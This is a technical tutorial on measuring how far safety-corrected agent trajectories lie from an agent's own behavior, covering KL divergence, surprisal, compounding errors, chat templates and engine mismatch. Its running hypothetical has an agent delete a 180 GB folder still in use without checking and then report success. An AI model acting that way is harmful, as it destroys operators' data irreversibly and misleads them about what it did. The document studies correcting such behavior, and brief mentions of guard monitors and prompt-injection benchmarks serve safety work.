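# Measuring how far edited trajectories lie from an agent's own behavior

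## Edited trajectories, the agent's own rollouts and why they differ

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It runs commands, opens web pages or edits files, reads the results, and chooses its next move. Agents sometimes do unsafe things, such as deleting data without being asked. One way to train this out of an agent is to rewrite the unsafe parts of recorded runs so that each run becomes safe, then train the agent on the rewritten records. These records are called edited trajectories, and a training set made of them is called corrected data. The person, program or model that makes the edits is called the corrector.

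The method is useful only if the corrected behavior transfers, meaning it appears when the agent acts alone on tasks outside the training set. Transfer can fail because edited records may contain actions the agent would almost never choose and situations it would never get into. A developer therefore has reason to measure how far the corrected data lies from the agent's own behavior.

### How an agent produces a trajectory

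*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most tool-using agents follow. The agent receives a task x. At turn t, it reads everything so far and samples an action aₜ, which may include written reasoning as well as a tool call. The environment (a shell, a browser, a file system) executes the call and returns an observation oₜ. The loop ends when the agent takes a finishing action or runs out of turns. The sequence x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on is a trajectory, and a trajectory the agent produces by acting on its own is a rollout.

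The state sₜ is everything the agent conditions on at turn t: the task, its earlier reasoning and actions, and the tool results. The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing its next output, so π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in state sₜ. Two runs can leave a disk or web page in the same condition and still put the agent in different states, because its earlier reasoning differs. The web agents trained in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) see only the latest page and everything they have written themselves, so much of their state is their own text.

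Supervised fine-tuning takes a recorded trajectory, puts each recorded history in front of the model, and adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded next action more probable. The loss for one trajectory is

L = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the log-probability of an action is the sum over its tokens. The negative log-probability of a token is its surprisal, in nats when the logarithm is natural. Tool results stay in the history but normally add nothing to the loss, as in the 30,395 demonstrations behind *Davinci-Tool* (2026). The model never acts during this training. Its training is teacher-forced: every history is given, whoever produced it. In deployment the agent is free-running, and each step follows from its own earlier steps.

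### One run and three ways to edit it

Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server. In steps 1 to 5 the agent looks for large directories and finds a 180 GB export folder that looks old. A nightly job is still writing to the folder, but at step 6 the agent deletes it without checking its contents or whether any program uses it. In steps 7 to 10 the agent confirms the free space, clears a package cache, checks again and reports success.

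| | Recorded run | Single-step edit | Regenerated ending | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | Agent's search | Unchanged | Unchanged | Corrector's search, in its own words |
| Step 6 | Deletes the folder | Lists the files and looks for programs using them | Same check | Same check, reworded |
| Result of step 6 | Empty output, 180 GB freed | Still the empty output of the deletion | Real listing with files from last night | Real listing if the corrector runs the command, invented if not |
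| Steps 7–10 | Confirms, clears cache, reports | Unchanged | Leaves the folder alone, clears cache, asks the operator | Same course, in the corrector's words |

The single-step edit makes no sense if the record is left continuous, because the agent lists files, sees nothing, and then finds 180 GB free. The usual remedy is to cut the record into pairs of a state and an action. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, attach one safe action to the agent's own unedited history. The same base model writes that action when given a version of the task that makes the harmful goal explicit. (They use the pairs to train an add-on encoder and keep the base model frozen.) Ishmam and Marino have a stronger model rewrite every step from the first mistake onward, each time given the agent's real history. The environment never executes the rewritten actions, so later observations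 don't change and every state in the data is one that the agent reached. The drawback is that at step 7 the agent learns from such data what to do after deleting the folder, but not what to do after checking it.

*EMBGuard* (2026) builds data for a guard model that monitors embodied agents. It marks one risky step in a run, inserts steps that remove the hazard, and then resumes the original actions. This is close to a single-step edit, but it makes the run longer.

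Regenerating the end of a trajectory avoids the contradiction because the later observations are responses to the new actions. *StepGuard* (2026), also a source of data for guard models, uses a simulated environment to re-run a plan from its first unsafe action, and later actions and observations change accordingly. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let the agent begin a software task, then hand control to a stronger model at a random turn. The stronger model continues to the end, and they train only on its part. At the handover, the history is the agent's own apart from a change of format, but each later turn adds more of the stronger model's actions and prose.

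An agent can write full rewrites of its own trajectories, without a different model. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, show the agent its own failed run with a verifier's feedback and ask it for a corrected trajectory. Where the benchmark allows, they execute each candidate from the same initial state, and they keep candidates that are both safe and useful. They call this on-policy because the agent writes the repairs. Under a stricter usage, which reserves "on-policy" for what the agent produces under its normal prompt, the repairs are off-policy. The fine-tuning also conditions on the repair prompt, which the agent will not have in deployment. Still, using off-policy data does not rule out transfer. On held-out tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the success rate of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model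 fell from 81% to 54% after two rounds, each of which also included reinforcement learning.

### Where the two gaps come from

The probability of a trajectory τ splits into factors. In the form that Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, use, with slightly different indices,

P(τ) = p(x) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · E(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(x) is the probability of the task, the π terms belong to the agent, and the E terms belong to the environment. Write μ for the corrector's policy and Q for the distribution of trajectories that it produces. The environment reacts in the same way to the same action in the same state, whoever took it, so its terms cancel in the ratio:

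P(τ) / Q(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The cancellation requires that the environment actually produced the observations. Editing a single step and leaving the rest of the record unchanged can break this condition. For example, if an edit replaces a command that deletes files with one that lists them, the record still shows the deletion's empty output instead of a list of files. No policy could have generated that record, and comparing only the policy terms will not reveal the error.

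Suppose that in state s₆ the agent checks the folder with probability 0.02 and otherwise deletes it. In the regenerated ending, everything up to and including s₆ is familiar, so the gap at step 6 comes only from the policy term. Checking the folder has a surprisal of 3.9 nats.

The other gap is in the states. The probability that the agent reaches a given state is the product of all the policy and environment terms before it, so the probability of reaching the state after the check includes the factor 0.02. The agent gets there in at most one run in fifty, even if its next action there would be ordinary. In the full rewrite, this gap starts at step 1, because the corrector words that step differently and every later state contains the new wording.

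Some of these unfamiliar states are more worrying than others. If training succeeds and the agent starts to check folders, the state after the check becomes common, and the agent needs data about it. The states in the rewritten search become common only if the agent also adopts the corrector's way of searching, which doesn't affect whether the folder survives. Conversely, the agent may often reach dangerous states that the corrected data lacks, such as when it finds a large database directory by another route.

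### KL divergence over steps

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the difference between two distributions as one number:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E over τ from P of [ log P(τ) − log Q(τ) ]

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over trajectories drawn from P, of the log ratio of each trajectory's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if P can produce a trajectory that Q cannot. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. For example, suppose that at step 6 the corrector checks with probability 0.95 and deletes with probability 0.05. The divergence is then 2.84 nats from agent to corrector and 3.52 nats from corrector to agent.

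For whole trajectories, the logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum, and the environment terms have already gone. Averaging over the action at each state gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E over τ from P of Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ μ(· | sₜ) )

The divergence KL(P ‖ Q) between the agent's trajectory distribution P and the corrector's distribution Q is the sum of the divergences between their next-action distributions at the states the agent visits. The reverse, KL(Q ‖ P), sums over the states the corrector visits. Fine-tuning the agent on the corrector's complete runs lowers KL(Q ‖ P), because the expected loss equals KL(Q ‖ P) plus a constant that does not depend on the agent. In deployment, however, the agent's behavior depends on its choices in the states it visits itself.

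### How small errors compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classical worst case. Suppose a trained policy disagrees with an expert with probability ε per step, measured in the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen. The other comes from the number of steps that remain, because a mistake can put the policy in states absent from the training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the end.

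Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. If the predictor has a 1% chance of error at each step (ε = 0.01) when given the correct previous output, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes over 10 steps and 1 over 100. When it has to use its own previous output instead, it makes about 0.5 mistakes over 10 steps and nearly 29 over 100.

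If the error rate is ε in the policy's own states instead, the excess cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. In many tasks u is small because the expert can recover within a few steps. But if an action does irreversible harm, u may be large however well the data covers the agent's states. For example, a careful successor that takes over at step 7 cannot restore a deleted folder.

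*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) qualifies the quadratic bound for imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. It assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert. If the expert is deterministic, the range of total reward is fixed, and the policy shares its parameters across steps, as language models do, then the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon. The paper's experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with this result. The proof treats training as estimating the whole distribution of trajectories, which is another form of the reversed sum in the previous section.

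The theorem of Foster and colleagues depends on the assumption that the class of policies contains the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that when it does not, errors under next-token training can grow with length even though the class contains a good policy. Their practical example is distilling a powerful model into a weaker one. In edited data, hindsight can also put the corrector outside the class. A corrector who has read the whole disk run knows that the folder is in use, and may steer around it at step 3 for reasons that no policy could infer from s₃. Corrected data also tends to fall outside the theorem because it contains single-step edits and regenerated endings, while the theorem requires complete runs by one expert, sampled from the start.

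Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence from agents. They let a 4-billion-parameter model work on 100 software tasks and measured its per-token KL divergence from the stronger model that had supplied its training data, using the states that the smaller model visited. When they fine-tuned the smaller model on the stronger model's runs alone, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on, a modest rebound that is far from quadratic. The divergence stayed near 0.10 when they collected the training states from runs in which the two models shared the turns. This is a variant of DAgger, a method that asks an expert for the right action in states the learner reaches.

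### Why the right distance is not zero

Corrected data at distance zero from the agent's own behavior would contain only what the agent already does, including the deletion at step 6. The safe action has to be unlikely at first, or there is nothing to teach. A developer can hope to remove only the distance that comes with the edit but serves no safety purpose.

Ishmam and Marino found that that part can be large. They had GPT-5.5 correct the failed web runs of small models and compared the surprisal of the corrections with that of the small models' own text. The corrections had several times the perplexity (the exponential of the mean surprisal per token). The increase reached a factor of about ten in the reasoning and was much smaller in the actions. The action tokens that repair the failure carried only a few percent of the training loss, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trains the model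 on wording. In the disk example, the decision to check contributes 3.9 nats once. If the corrector adds 60 tokens of reasoning, each 1 nat more surprising than the agent's own prose, the wording contributes 60 nats.

How the edit was made also affected what the agent learned. The figures below are success rates on web tasks for a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with the same loss in every case.

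| Who makes the edit, and in whose style | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Stronger model edits, imitating examples of the agent's style | 41.1% |
| Stronger model edits in its own style | 33.0% |
| Agent proposes, stronger model judges and fixes | 27.8% |
| Stronger model edits, then a second pass restyles the text | 25.9% |
| Agent edits its own failures | 24.3% |
| Stronger model takes over and finishes the run | 17.5% |

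Matching the agent's style improved performance by 8 points. But the agent's own edits, which should lie closest to its policy, did worse than the stronger model's edits in a different style. Ishmam and Marino attribute this to the agent's difficulty in identifying which of its decisions were wrong, and they suspect that the second restyling pass damages the reasoning. Lauffer and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning an agent on its own runs could make it significantly worse, even when they kept only the successful runs. Closeness to the agent's policy therefore does not make up for a poor correction. These results all concern competence, though, and the relative importance of closeness and correction quality may differ for safety, where the agent may be able to perform the safe action but not inclined to.

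The surplus can also do harm. For a simplified class of policies, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) separates fine-tuning updates into a part that changes meaning and a part that changes style. It proves that fitting a teacher's style can cause errors on a task the model had already mastered, if the teacher's stylistic preference is stronger for one class of meaning than for another. Corrected data could plausibly meet that condition when the corrector's prose appears only around the safe actions.

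Format also adds surplus distance. Prompts and tool-call syntax differ between models, so Lauffer and colleagues had to convert histories when control passed to the stronger model and convert the finished runs back for training. The corrector adds further surplus distance when it rewrites earlier steps that were already safe. In the disk example, the edit is meant to change one decision and what follows from it, but a full rewrite also changes the five harmless steps before it.

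A single number is unlikely to sort these out. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared two versions of a small model whose visited states had drifted from the original's by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092 on a standard distance between samples. One had kept 83% of its scores on two unrelated tests and the other 95%. Nie's experiment is small and its distance rests on crude word features, but the result is reason enough to look at more than one quantity. Four are in use here:

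- **Likelihood** is how probable the agent finds the corrected data, usually reported as mean surprisal per token.
- **State coverage** is the share of the states the agent visits that have similar states in the corrected data.
- **The spread of importance weights** shows how unevenly the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies is distributed, and the effective sample size turns that spread into the number of equally weighted samples that the data is worth.
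- **The gap between safety scores** is the difference between how safely the agent acts when it continues given histories and how safely it acts when free-running from the start of a task.

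## Setting up a fair comparison

All four measures compare a fixed set of trajectories with a policy, and all four can be large for reasons unrelated to the edit. The wrong prompt, a changed newline or a second inference server adds distance. A developer should settle the choices below before computing anything, because once the results are in, it is easy to keep whichever settings make the data look good.

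### The data stays still and the policy moves

Fine-tuning changes the policy but not the corrected data, so the distance between them changes from one checkpoint to the next. Measuring from the model before training gives the distance that training has to cover. Only this version is available before the training run, so a measure meant to predict transfer has to start from it. A checkpoint midway through training shows whether the distance is shrinking on examples outside the training set. The trained model determines which states matter, because transfer depends on the states it reaches.

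In the disk-space example, coverage computed from the original agent's rollouts would give almost no weight to the state after the folder check, so it would hide a lack of data about what to do next. Scoring the trained model on its own training examples causes the opposite error. Those examples look close to the policy because training directly raised their probability.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, describe this movement and measure it. They define the policy-label divergence between the fixed labels q and the policy π at training step t:

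PLD = E over x of KL( q(· | x) ‖ πₜ(· | x) )

With a single reference answer y* for each prompt x, q puts all its probability on y*, and the divergence reduces to −log πₜ(y* | x), the ordinary training loss. Computing it on held-out prompts makes it informative. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and also tracked its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science quiz that was not in the training data.

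| Training step | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MATH accuracy | Loss, held-out data | Loss, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 48.1% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 52.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 56.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5% | 61.2% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2% | 62.4% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

At step 5,000 the training data looks almost perfectly on-policy, while the loss on held-out data from the same source has more than doubled since step 1,000. Khan and colleagues interpret the rise as the policy drifting away from the labels and treat that drift as a major cause of forgetting. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because ARC-Challenge accuracy had already lost 14.6 of its eventual 21.7 points by step 1,000, when the held-out loss was still falling. MATH accuracy also kept improving while the held-out loss rose, so a late checkpoint can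 assign the reference text a lower probability and still do the task better.

Trajectory-Mixed Supervision changes the training labels as the policy changes. It runs ordinary fine-tuning once, saves ten checkpoints along the way, and has each checkpoint answer the training prompts. It then restarts from the original model and trains it on a mixture of one quarter reference answers and three quarters checkpoint answers. On a 3-billion-parameter model, ARC-Challenge accuracy was 80.5% before any training, 42.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 79.2% after Trajectory-Mixed Supervision. In a small tool-use pilot, the score rose from 48.6 to 66.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 67.9 with Trajectory-Mixed Supervision.

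Among the supervised methods, higher divergence went with more forgetting. This result concerns what a model retains after training, including its resistance to jailbreak prompts, and is weaker evidence about whether a newly taught safe action will appear in an agent's own runs.

### Text is on-policy only under a prompt

The same model can find a sentence likely under one prompt and very unlikely under another. This matters when an agent writes its own corrections, because developers usually show it things that it will not have in deployment, such as the failed run, a verifier's feedback or a plan. Call this extra material z. The model samples its correction a from π(· | s, z), but in deployment it acts from π(· | s). On average, removing z raises the surprisal of the correction by

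E over a from π(· | s, z) of [ log π(a | s, z) − log π(a | s) ] = KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s) )

which is never negative. Scoring under the repair prompt therefore understates the distance by exactly this amount. Suppose the verifier's feedback mentions that a nightly job uses the export folder. With the feedback in view, the agent checks the folder with probability 0.9, a surprisal of 0.1 nats. Without it, the probability is 0.02 and the surprisal 3.9 nats. The missing 3.8 nats are what the training has to teach.

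In *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model turns a successful terminal session into a runbook, a written plan with milestones, checks and common pitfalls. The same model then solves the task again in a fresh sandbox with the runbook in its prompt, and the training record leaves the runbook out. The result can easily pass for on-policy data, because every word comes from the model in training and every observation from a real environment. But the actions may still be improbable for that model when it sees only the task.

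As safeguards, the model screens runbooks for leaked answers and flags values in the new run that neither the task nor the environment supplied. These checks should catch a leaked password, but probably not a suspiciously well-informed choice of where to look first. Yin and colleagues also keep the repair prompt during fine-tuning, and a low loss under that prompt is compatible with high surprisal in deployment.

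Scoring each correction under both prompts takes little compute and shows which tokens rise most in surprisal when z is removed. These should include the safe decision itself. Others will be leaks, such as a reference to "the previous attempt" in a history that has none.

The deployment prompt also includes the rest of the context: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, and the rules for shortening old history. These details can change results substantially. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that tool-calling scores are highly sensitive to the system prompt, how the multi-turn template is constructed, and how earlier reasoning carries forward. *RTPO* (2026) describes an error specific to long runs, in which the agent acts on a truncated or summarized history but the trainer scores its actions under the full history. The omitted part grows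 with every turn, so the error affects late steps most.

The harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, also affects what a recorded session looks like. Li, Shi and colleagues collected their original successful sessions under three harnesses, only one of which was the deployment harness. Fine-tuning on those sessions lowered the share of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks the model solved within three attempts from 57.0% to 53.4%. Fine-tuning instead on the rewritten sessions, all under the deployment harness, raised it to 74.2%. But the rewritten set was more than five times larger, so the difference cannot be attributed to the harness alone.

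Sampling settings can also distort the comparison. Many servers discard all but the most likely tokens at each position, which gives some of the corrector's words a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprisal. Scoring under the full distribution at temperature 1 avoids this, but the baseline must be scored the same way for the comparison to be fair.

### Which tokens to count

The score should exclude tool results, as the training loss does. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) masks them when training a terminal agent on runs that can reach 300 or more tool calls, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a general training system, masks every token that the model did not generate. Suppose the agent writes 80 tokens at 0.6 nats each and receives a 900-token file listing at 1.5 nats each. Including the listing raises the average from 0.6 to 1.43 nats, a figure that mostly reflects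 how predictable the file names are.

A fair comparison also requires checking the divisor. Yang and colleagues warn that dividing by the number of small training batches instead of the number of counted tokens can inflate a per-token figure by three orders of magnitude.

Even with the right tokens, one average mixes quantities that have different meanings, such as the reasoning and the actions that differed so much in Ishmam and Marino's corrections. Four separate averages are more useful:

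| | Unedited steps | Edited steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Should match the recorded run; a gap suggests a formatting fault | Mostly the corrector's wording |
| **Tool calls** | The same test, applied to syntax | The safety decision, plus any difference in format |

The unedited steps serve as a control only up to the first edit. Until then, the agent's tokens follow its original history, so their surprisal should be the same as when the agent wrote them. After the edit, the history is different, so a rise in surprisal may be a real effect of the edit. For example, in the single-step edit of the disk run, the agent's unchanged report that it freed 180 GB becomes very surprising once the deletion is removed from the record.

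Formatting is the most common source of false distance. A chat template is code that turns a list of messages into one token sequence, with markers showing whose turn it is. Developers tend to store trajectories as messages and reapply the template when scoring, which may produce different tokens from those the agent saw. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that applying a template to a whole conversation is not the same as applying it to the parts and joining them. For example, the template for Qwen models can remove an earlier marker that opens the model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that templates drop reasoning from before the last user message. Their harness sends every tool result as a user message, so earlier reasoning is dropped each time a tool returns a result. They also found that tool calls passed through a parser come back with different spacing.

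A subtler problem is that one string can have several tokenizations. A model may write a word as two tokens where the tokenizer, given the same text, would produce one. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens by decoding and re-encoding four models' answers to arithmetic and word problems. At most 5.2% of answers and 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Templates and parsers caused changes more often in a few cases that Dong and Qin constructed. Reapplying a chat template preserved the text in 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of 9. These samples are small, but templates and tool-call syntax are probably worth checking before token boundaries.

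These differences affect behavior as well as scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space in the production template can significantly degrade a trained model. To guard against this, the models' developers render the history through the production template after every generation step and check that the string exactly matches the text stored during the rollout. The same test works for the unedited steps of corrected data.

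If the agent's original token IDs are available, it is better to keep them than to re-encode the text. Yang and colleagues kept them and found no altered tokens in the scored part of 1,402 samples. Text from a different model has no such IDs, so the closest substitute is to convert its tool calls to the agent's own syntax before applying the deployment template and tokenizer.

### A baseline from the agent's own runs

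Each measure needs a baseline that shows what it gives when there is no edit. The agent's own text has positive surprisal whenever it might have written more than one thing, so a mean surprisal of 0.5 nats per token is not a distance by itself. Two batches of the agent's own rollouts also never match exactly.

Suppose a developer collects eight fresh rollouts on each of the 200 tasks that the corrected data covers. The developer randomly splits each task's rollouts evenly between two halves, A and B, then treats B as the corrected data and computes each measure against A. The result is the distance that sampling alone produces, and repeating the split gives its range. If the halves typically differ by 0.01 nats per token and the corrected data lies 0.3 nats above A, the difference is real, but if the halves differ by 0.2, much of that 0.3 may be noise.

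The split has to put each rollout entirely in one half, because steps from one run share a history, and dividing them would make the halves look too similar. Both halves need the same tasks, or differences between tasks will count as distance. Each half also needs to be the same size as the corrected data, since a larger collection of states covers more of any other collection.

Fresh rollouts are necessary because the developer chose the records behind the corrected data for being unsafe, so they don't represent the agent's usual behavior. If the agent misbehaves in one run out of ten, those runs probably involve unusual tasks or odd early decisions, and they would lie some distance from typical behavior even without edits. Comparing the original unsafe records with the fresh rollouts measures this selection effect, and the remaining distance is due to the edit.

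Dong and Qin used a similar yardstick for a different quantity, the change that one training update makes to a model's weights. They measured the distance between updates on the same rollouts under two tokenizations, then divided it by the distance between updates on different batches. Splitting about one token in 25, which leaves the text identical, moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a new batch did. That is a fraction of a large distance, because with only eight rollouts per batch, the updates from two ordinary batches had a cosine similarity of just 0.308.

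The split-half distance also shrinks as samples grow, because random variation averages out. A consistent shift remains, so its ratio to the split-half distance rises. Dong and Qin predict that their ratio would double at about 650 rollouts per batch. The ratio therefore needs to be reported with the sample size.

### The numerical floor

Developers usually generate rollouts with an inference engine, which is built for speed, and compute losses with a separate training engine. The two engines assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights and input text are identical. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes this mismatch to differences in the engines' low-level code and in the order in which they add numbers, which affects the result because computers round after each addition. Even a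 single engine can give different results when the batch size changes. In the paper's experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average gap per token was small, but the gap reached nearly 1 nat on individual tokens. In an example from an 8-billion-parameter model, the most likely token differed between the two engines.

The size of the gap depends on the architecture. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored about 12 million tokens from each of two models with both kinds of engine. One model was dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights. The other was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. The two engines routed tokens to the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of the sampled positions. The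 gap in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), had a standard deviation of 0.10 for the dense model and 0.29 for the mixture of experts. For one token in a thousand, the gap exceeded 0.69 in the dense model and 2.04 in the mixture of experts.

The gap in log-odds, ε, hardly depended on how confident the model was. The gap in log-probability depended on it heavily. If the training engine gives a token probability p and the inference engine gives it q, then

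p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(ε)

With ε = 0.3, a token of probability 0.99 shifts by 0.003 nats and a token of probability 0.02 by 0.29 nats. The measurements for the mixture of experts follow the same pattern:

| Token's probability | Typical gap between engines, in nats |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.0007 |
| Above 0.999 | 0.00001 |

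This is awkward for corrected data, because the tokens that carry the correction are the improbable ones, where the noise is greatest. A typical gap is still small compared with the 3.9 nats of the folder check or the wording effect, where a threefold increase in perplexity amounts to 1.1 nats per token. In a 122-billion-parameter mixture of experts, Yang and colleagues measured a mean absolute gap of 0.021 nats per token, and 0.013 after they reused the original tokens and expert choices. Both figures include real change in the policy from one training update, so the numerical part is smaller.

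The floor matters more for single tokens and for whole trajectories. A gap of 0.013 nats that always had the same sign would add up to 130 nats over 10,000 tokens. If the signs are random, much of this cancels, but the cancellation can also hide problems. In one of the *Diagnosing* paper's training runs, standard estimates of the KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the model's reward was already falling. The average and largest absolute gaps are safer to report than a signed mean.

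Most of the problem disappears if one engine scores both the corrected data and the baseline, at the same precision and batch size. A developer can measure the remaining floor by scoring the baseline rollouts in both engines and comparing the results. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch depends on the weights that training has produced, so a floor measured on the original model may not hold for the trained one. The *Diagnosing* paper's rollout engine, VeXact, removes the mismatch entirely. It matches its training engine bit for bit by sharing the model code and fixing the order of additions, though this makes it somewhat slower.

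### Checklist

1. Record the checkpoint behind every number. Use the original model for the distance to cover, held-out corrected data for later checkpoints, and the trained model's rollouts for the states that matter.
2. Score under the deployment prompt, with repair instructions, feedback and private plans removed and the history shortened as it will be in use.
3. Mask tool results, divide by the number of counted tokens, and report reasoning and actions, edited and unedited, as four figures.
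4. Render the unedited steps through the deployment template and require an exact match with the recorded text.
5. Compute every measure between two halves of fresh rollouts on the same tasks, with matching sample sizes.
6. Score everything in one engine, and measure the gap to a second engine at each checkpoint.

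## How likely the agent finds the corrected data

Likelihood is the easiest of the four measures to compute. Once the prompt, template and baseline are in place, a developer only has to feed the corrected trajectories to the agent and read off the probability of each recorded token. The result is harder to interpret, because the corrector's prose and the safe decision both contribute to the likelihood.

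### What one forward pass yields

When a language model reads a sequence, it outputs at every position a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. A single forward pass over a recorded trajectory therefore produces every distribution that scoring requires, and the model generates nothing. Let xₖ be a recorded token and cₖ everything before it. The developer can then compute

surprisal = − log π(xₖ | cₖ)

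rank = 1 + the number of tokens more probable than xₖ

entropy = − Σᵥ π(v | cₖ) log π(v | cₖ)

where v runs over the vocabulary. Entropy does not depend on the recorded token. It is the average surprisal that the model's own choice would have at that position, so it is low where the model is nearly sure what comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal, so a perplexity of 5 means that the recorded tokens had a probability of 1/5 on (geometric) average.

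Tokens with the same surprisal can have different ranks. Suppose that at step 6 of the disk run the agent starts a deletion command with probability 0.98 and a listing command with probability 0.02. The listing has a surprisal of 3.9 nats but ranks 2nd. In the middle of a sentence, where dozens of words would fit, a word with the same probability might rank 12th. Computing an exact rank requires comparing the token with the whole vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens. *LARK* (2026), a method for selecting reasoning data, avoids a full sort by capping the rank, which doesn't affect the score if the score uses only the capped value.

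### The disk run in numbers

Suppose the agent writes 400 tokens in the disk run, 40 of them in step 6, and its own rollouts average 0.4 nats of surprisal per token. The single-step edit consists of separate state-action pairs, so every unedited step keeps its original history and surprisal.

| | Own rollouts | Single-step edit | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 (40 tokens), nats per token | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
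| Other steps (360 tokens), nats per token | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| Perplexity | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Excess over own rollouts, whole run | – | 84 nats | 244 nats |
| Share of excess outside step 6 | – | 0% | 74% |

The mean for the single-step edit is (360 × 0.4 + 40 × 2.5) / 400 = 0.61 nats per token. In the full rewrite, the agent finds step 6 slightly more likely because it follows five steps in the corrector's voice. The other 360 tokens are less likely than in the single-step edit, and they account for 180 of the 244 excess nats. Both versions teach the same decision, so the gap between 0.61 and 1.01 comes entirely from the wording.

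Most of the excess inside step 6 is wording too. Let D be the set of all actions that check the folder, however the agent phrases them. The surprisal of the recorded action a in state s splits into two parts:

− log π(a | s) = − log π(D | s) − log π(a | s, D)

The first part is the surprisal of the decision, 3.9 nats. The second is the surprisal of the particular wording, given that decision. In the single-step edit, the decision makes up less than 5% of the 84-nat excess, consistent with the few percent of the loss that Ishmam and Marino found on action tokens. A developer can't compute π(D | s) from a forward pass, because the check has too many possible wordings, but can estimate it by sampling, say, 200 next steps in state s₆ and counting the checks.

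The mean also depends on the length of the run. If the disk run had 4,000 tokens instead of 400, the same edit would raise the mean from 0.40 to only 0.42.

Step length also affects the mean loss per token. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that methods that select data by average log-probability consistently pick samples with longer reasoning steps. A plausible reason is that the first token of a step is hard to predict, and a longer step averages it with more tokens that are easier to predict. If the first token has a loss of 3 nats and the others 0.4 each, the mean loss is 0.66 for steps of 10 tokens and 0.47 for steps of 40. Safety edits often add short steps, such as listing a folder or looking for open files, and these would raise the mean loss even if the agent had written every word itself.

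For these reasons, the total excess in the edited steps is more informative than the mean over the run. The spread is also useful. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting fine-tuning results before training, uses both the mean and the standard deviation of token losses under the untrained model. Datasets with a high mean typically produced faster early improvement but less stable training.

### Why the excess is not a KL divergence

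Ishmam and Marino define a "perplexity premium" that compares a correction y* with the agent's own response y to the same history:

premium = mean surprisal of y* − mean surprisal of y

They score both under the model that produced the failed runs. Holding the history fixed removes any difference in states, but the premium is still not a KL divergence between the corrector and the agent.

Leave aside the division by length, and average over many responses in one state. The surprisal of the corrections becomes the cross-entropy H(μ, π), and the surprisal of the agent's own responses becomes the agent's entropy H(π). *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety data that they write themselves, states the standard identity H(μ, π) = H(μ) + KL(μ ‖ π). It follows that

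excess surprisal = KL(μ ‖ π) + H(μ) − H(π)

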